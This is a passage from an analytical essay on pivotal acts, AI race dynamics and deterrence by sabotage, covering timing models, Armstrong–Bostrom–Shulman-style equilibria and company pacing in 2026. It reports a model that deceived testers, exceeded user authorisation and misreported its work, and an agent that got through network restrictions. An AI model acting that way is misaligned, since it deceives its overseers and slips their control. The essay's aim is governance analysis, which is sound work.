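AI is shortening the thinking and programming parts of a plan. Anthropic's agents took about 60 hours to find their attack on HAWK, and a developer with a strong general model might turn it into a specialised codebreaker in months. So B could be short for any system whose work resembles what general models already do, but very long for the kind of narrow inventor that Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed, since nobody knows how to build one.

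The act itself usually includes steps that software can't speed up much. Suppose it takes three months of analysis, then twelve months of installing equipment and inspecting data centres. If AI made the analysis ten times as fast, D would fall only from 15 months to about 12.3. Making the analysis instantaneous would save only about nine more days.

Most existing estimates for physical and political steps are in years. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take a year or two to develop, and Aguirre allows about a year for the United States alone to introduce registration and chip controls. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which control their own systems and know why they need to replace their vulnerable cryptography, do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. They want the change, but a pivotal act would have to reach organisations that do not want it.

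People disagree about how much AI can shorten this kind of delay. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that new technology spreads only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades too, however quickly the models improve.

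Adoption inside AI companies looks very different. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents used about $600 of computation a day, Help Net Security reports. By October, OpenAI put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day. These researchers understand the tools, pay nothing for them personally, and don't need a regulator's approval to use them.

Both sides of this dispute could be right, which would be the worst combination for someone planning a pivotal act. AI companies' rapid adoption shortens G, while the slow pace of governments, factories and power companies keeps D long. A rival needs computing power and faster research to build a superintelligence. It does not need the rest of the economy to adopt AI first, so slow adoption is a poor reason for calm, though critics of short forecasts sometimes cite it as one.

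Acting unilaterally avoids the delays of slow institutions. A cyberattack on rival laboratories requires no new law or factory, so D might be only a few months. This is part of why unilateral plans appeal to people who expect AGI soon, but acting without others' agreement gives them no reason to maintain the results.

The slowest proposals involve changing or copying human minds. Enhanced embryos would need two decades to grow up. Brain emulation has no such fixed delay, but it is a long way off. In 2024, researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many, and an emulation would need more information than a wiring diagram contains. AI might greatly speed up tracing neurons from images, but someone would still have to preserve the tissue, scan it and test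 whether the copy worked.

### Two scenarios

The following scenarios start in December 2026, and all times are in months. The arrival dates are based on the forecasts above, and the times for B and D are illustrative.

In the **fast arrival** scenario, a rival has a superintelligence in December 2027, so G = 12. This date matches the early end of the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

In the **slow arrival** scenario, a rival has a superintelligence in December 2032, so G = 72. In Kwa's model, AI is doing nearly all AI research by around that date.

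| Plan | B | D | Total | Fast arrival | Slow arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals' computers with a specialised hacking system | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 months to spare | 66 months to spare |
| Use AI to set up worldwide monitoring of chips | 6 | 18 | 24 | 12 months late | 48 months to spare |
| Build a narrow inventor and deploy the technology it designs | 48 | 36 | 84 | 72 months late | 12 months late |

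The monitoring plan succeeds if the rival arrives after December 2028 and fails if the rival arrives earlier. Building the AI faster would not be enough in the fast scenario, because even if the system were ready today, the 18 months of deployment would end half a year after the rival arrives. Starting the diplomatic and engineering work early would help more, since it could shorten the deployment time, D.

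The narrow inventor is too late in both scenarios. With slow arrival, its builders could succeed by cutting B from 48 months to less than 36. With fast arrival, no improvement in B would be enough, because deployment alone takes three times the available time. The inventor can therefore succeed only if superintelligence arrives late and the breakthrough in narrow AI comes early. These conditions are hard to combine, because if AI progress is slow in general, the inventor will probably take longer to build as well.

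Both scenarios leave enough time for sabotage, even if preparation takes twice as long as planned. Whether it helps depends on how quickly rivals recover.

### How much time an act would buy

An attack that deleted a rival's newest model would gain little. Since Anthropic could finish three training runs in about four months, a developer that kept its chips, staff and methods could probably replace a lost model within months. The developer would also improve its security, making a second attack harder.

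Destroying hardware would gain more time. Suppose an act eliminated 99% of rivals' computing power and prevented them from making new chips. At the rate of algorithmic improvement that Aguirre cites, better algorithms would make up for the loss in about five years. But researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. In Cotra's simple model, researchers with 1% of their computing power would work at a tenth of their previous pace, so recovery would take about 50 years. The model was never meant for such an extreme case, so these figures mainly show that the delay depends heavily on whether people can improve algorithms without large experiments. A single project that kept its chips hidden would shorten the delay considerably.

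Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give to a powerful AI, argues that shutting down every competing project may not give people much time because of "internal time pressure". The winners would no longer fear that somebody else will build a superintelligence first, but they may have other reasons to hurry.

People might have several reasons to launch a superintelligence rather than keep delaying it. A leader who expects to lose control of the project in two years may want to launch while still in charge. Members of the team may have relatives with fatal diseases that a superintelligence might cure. A government may worry that its monitoring will break down, and prefer to go ahead while it still has a choice. People outside the project could also demand the benefits of AI, especially if the project had promised a brief delay.

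The time gained by a pivotal act ends when rivals recover or when the people in control are no longer willing to wait, whichever comes first. If the act holds rivals back for ten years but the people in control launch a superintelligence after two, alignment researchers get only two years. MIRI once expected that aligning most kinds of AGI would add several years to a project, so two years could be too short even if the act worked perfectly.

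Narrow AI offers some protection, because an owner whose only powerful system breaks codes would have to build a general system before it could launch a superintelligence. But a group able to stop every other developer would probably have plenty of chips and skilled staff to do so. It could not, however, cite competition as a reason to start. An agreement could require several governments to approve any such project, so that one impatient leader could not end the delay alone. The agreement would have to be in place before the act succeeded, since the winners would have much less reason to accept it afterwards.

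## What competition does to caution

A developer that fears losing a race may skip safety work to go faster. Skipping it lowers G in the timing condition, B + D < G, so anyone building a narrow system has less time. It also makes the superintelligence that arrives in month G more dangerous. Researchers have modeled this effect mathematically since at least 2013. In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down, so researchers can now compare the models with some real behavior.

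### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

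A team that wins safely gets 1. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The range of capability among the teams, μ, determines how much a team gains by taking fewer precautions. If the range is wide, the best team is usually so far ahead that a small cut in safety by another team doesn't change who wins. If it is close to zero, a small cut in safety can decide the race, and the teams end up taking no precautions.

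Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory could lack this knowledge even if it knows its staff and budget, because it may not know how hard AI is to build. The teams are then in identical positions, so they settle on the same safety level, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. We can find that level by supposing that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε and comparing what it gains with what it loses.

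Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Where the cut turns defeat into victory, the team gets s instead of s(1 − e), an improvement of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

**se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)**

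Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take every precaution if the range μ is at least the enmity e times the number of teams n. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams choose a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and there is no disaster. Five teams choose 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

The five teams have no reason to change their safety levels. If one of them cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 21%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the team, so it would gain 0.002. But it would also add 0.01 to the danger in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, and this loss of 0.002 would cancel the gain. The two-team result is fragile, since raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers safety to 0.83 and produces a 17% chance of disaster.

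### Why more information can raise the danger

With the same range and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it can win only if its rivals are even weaker. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.5. A team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.67.

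If everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the race is. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ and has chosen safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning would be the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. It therefore gives up as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level. With enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 when the gap is 0.1, but full safety when the gap is 0.5.

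Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as more knowledge meaning more danger, but their formulas support a weaker claim. Complete ignorance is always safest. At maximum enmity, knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but in the table the order is reversed. Extra competitors do not always increase the risk either. If teams know only their own capability and the capability range is 5 instead of 1, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four others.

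*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a later model of races between states and explains when openness helps. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart in the race and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Overall, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning a small lead is very likely to bring victory. A state that overestimates its rival also takes needless risks. Allied physicists hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, but the German project turned out to be far behind.

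The winner of a race to carry out a pivotal act could stop everyone else, so the race is likely to be very decisive. Two developers in such a race could each become less careful if both publish how close they are to succeeding.

### A narrow project in the race

Suppose one of the five teams in the example gives up on general AI and works only on a narrow system. With four teams left, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. The team has made the race somewhat safer before finishing its narrow system, but it can no longer influence what precautions the winner takes.

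A team that builds a narrow system while still racing to build a general superintelligence may become more dangerous. If five teams know only their own capabilities, each chooses a safety level of one third of its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses 0.2. If that team moves half its researchers to the narrow system and its capability in the main race drops to 0.3, it lowers its safety level to 0.1.

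Rivals might count the narrow team as a competitor, because its success would end their own projects. That would bring the number of teams back to five and erase the improvement. If the threat also raises everyone's enmity to 1, as Critch's account of announced intentions suggests it might, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Whether a narrow project makes the race safer therefore depends partly on what its rivals believe its purpose is.

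The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether the narrow team would finish before a general superintelligence arrives. It also does not let teams sabotage one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium requires, but they do not model a treaty.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Narrow AI could be useful in such a pact, because a leader could offer tools for medicine or engineering to a rival that stayed out of general AI.

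The basic model also ignores imitation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that already work and use cheaper versions of the same training material. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back new models for six months, the Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for about as long, so the gap might barely change. A leader that slowed down would then lose less of its lead than the basic model implies, and G could grow even without a treaty. Slowing down would help less if the next developer in line could advance without copying anyone.

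The model only partly accounts for shared losses. A disaster hurts every team equally, but the model leaves out people outside the race, who would suffer most of the harm. Some models go further and confine the loss to the team that caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds in which unsafe teams move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, and a disaster wipes out only the unsafe team's own gains. That assumption fits a company ruined by its own faulty product, but not a superintelligence that escapes control.

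### Races that unfold over time

Speed can reduce safety even if nobody skips a test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea that a developer is safe while its systems stay within the range of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research extends this range, but much of it has to be done on the systems available at the time. A developer that hurries spends less time at each level of capability, so it learns less before moving to the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

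*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can delay using a risky technology until they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. This reverses part of the earlier result, in which weak teams took the greatest risks. But this restraint depends on how hostile the rivals are, and a plan to shut down other countries' AI projects would increase that hostility.

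Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between countries is self-defeating. Governments would race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a government about to lose has a strong reason to attack first, and a government that hurries is more likely to lose control of what it builds. Even a successful project would concentrate enough power to endanger democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did.

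A narrow system would avoid only some of these dangers. Its builders would probably be less likely to lose control of it, but it would still have to give them a decisive advantage, and that advantage creates the risks of war and concentrated power.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) works out when companies would slow down without a government telling them to. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

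If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader goes only a limited distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose two firms are level and face a constant risk of disaster whenever their capabilities are ahead of safety research. Racing would increase both firms' profits by 4% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities do in a race. Keeping pace with safety halves profit growth to 2%, so both firms do better by pacing if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 2% a year. Even then, they might race because they distrust each other. Pacing is more likely when safety research is faster and firms are more patient, but it is harder when capabilities stay hidden for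 a while, because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Openness therefore has opposite effects in different models. In the one-off race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that can see each other may cut back on safety to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting their speed, so openness lets them respond to cheating. Real companies are closer to the second situation, but they could move toward the first if one of them expected its next system to give it a permanent win.

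### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Another 2026 model, from the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might shorten the final stage of AI development, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this stage in 18 months. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each can use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule.

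The extra 51 months matter a great deal for a narrow project. In the earlier illustration, setting up worldwide chip monitoring took 24 months. If work began at the start of Gan's period, it would finish six months late in the race but 45 months early under the common rule.

The companies hurry because they are competing for a commercial prize and because each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. Gan removes each of these causes from the model in turn to calculate its share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The shares depend on which cause is removed first, but on average competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, competition's share falls to 44%.

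A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety while they continue to race lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. But if all companies published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. A secret narrow project, by contrast, needs a lead that its rivals cannot copy. Gan also points out that published discoveries would reach foreign rivals.

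These figures are illustrative, and several of the most important are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of competition until racing companies chose the assumed speed. The model can therefore show how much a common rule might help if companies race this hard, but not that they do. No strength of competition fits the assumed research spending if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best scientists, which many people who worry about superintelligence would dispute.

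### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can also slow each other down by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this possibility already deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

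If one state seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage through AI, the others would sabotage its project. They could start with espionage and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on training runs, and finally bomb data centres. A state that expected this would have little to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of each other's projects to avoid mistakes.

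A narrow pivotal project would probably be a target too. Rivals fear losing power, and a specialised hacking system that can disable their computers would take it from them as surely as a general one. The owner could promise to use the system only against unsafe AI, but rivals would have no way to check.

The project might be harder to find, since a narrow system can need far less computing power than a general model. If a rival has a 5% chance of discovering it each month, the six-month sabotage plan described earlier would have about a 74% chance of staying secret, the 24-month monitoring plan 29%, and the seven-year plan for a narrow inventor only about 1%. Monitoring also requires placing inspectors and new equipment in other countries, which nobody could do secretly. The plans that could stay secret are therefore the most aggressive ones, and rivals that know this have a reason to treat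 any secret laboratory as a threat.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas progress in AI is gradual and much of it consists of ideas and software. Companies keep their newest models private, so a rival might not know that anyone had crossed the line, or might learn of it too late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, half of the progress from automated engineering to superhuman science happens in the last three of its 18 months.

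Sabotage only delays a project, and a state that expected an attack could spread its chips over many sites, bury them or work faster before the attack. A mistaken or exaggerated warning could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of sabotage works between states, but several of the developers closest to superintelligence are companies in the same country.

Deterrence might still discourage an open national race. It is much less useful to people who want a pivotal act, because it preserves a balance of power that such an act would have to overturn. A state that could sabotage everyone else's AI and protect its own would already have the decisive advantage its rivals feared, and would no longer be deterring them.

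### What the companies did in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to make it possible.

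The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off".

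This is good evidence that a leading company will give up a launch during a race, but weaker evidence that it will slow down. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, because those flaws would have harmed its own customers. The race models concern dangers that fall largely on other people, so a company has less to gain from caution.

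In a separate pause, OpenAI stopped a training run and temporarily halted similar work on its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company described this as having a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

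Six weeks is less than 3% of the 51 months that separate racing from a common rule in Gan's model. But it is about half of a three-month lead, so it could be a large sacrifice for a company and still make little difference to when superintelligence arrives. The models also predict some caution, since the five teams in the basic model choose a safety level of 0.4, not zero. To measure the effect of competition, we would need to know how careful these companies would be without rivals, and nobody can observe that.

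The companies' public commitments are looser still. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for four layers of safety controls and audits but does not limit speed or impose penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Mint reports in *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Gan expects the audits to reduce some risks without slowing the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

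Critics also doubt that a company can encourage caution by competing at the frontier. Amodei argues that Anthropic starts a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its responsible practices to attract staff and customers, and says the company has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that some practices spread this way but replies that Anthropic's progress also pushes others to race to superintelligence. Whether spreading these practices is worth the added racing depends on how good they are, and Mowshowitz thinks they are still badly inadequate.

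### Agreeing on a limit

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for common standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits over time, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same distrust keeps firms racing even when both would do better by pacing.

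The suggested yardstick, perplexity, comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text, and a lower score is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the logarithm of this score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At around 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

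He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method, reading a model's written reasoning. He has not said where the first limit should be. OpenAI published its own scores even though competitors can use them to see where it stands. Publishing scores could intensify a close race, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. But companies cannot keep to a shared limit if they don't know how close the others are to it.

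Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores as well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but finds three faults with using this one as a limit. Among these faults, the score covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

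Models that predict text about equally well can differ greatly in overall capability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score for predicting text, but rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but rated only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on text prediction would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

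Kaplan's other objections are about how competitors would respond. A company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the score got worse but the model did not. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants monitoring and automated research to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

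Gan's common rule depends on companies being able to agree on a single quantity to limit, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet agreed on how to measure their speed. They have exchanged data that companies normally keep secret, which suggests that at least one of them has some interest in holding back. But as of early December, they have no agreed limit, no inspector and no penalty for going over.

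Foreign competition makes agreement harder. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead seems too small, policies meant to create room for caution will only increase the leader's speed.

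A limit based on text-prediction scores would help a narrow project by slowing general language models without restricting a system trained on protein structures or formal proofs, which has no comparable score. But developers built today's strongest specialist systems in mathematics and programming by training general models further. A company could build a powerful codebreaker that way while staying within the limit, and its rivals could use the same method to make their general systems more capable.
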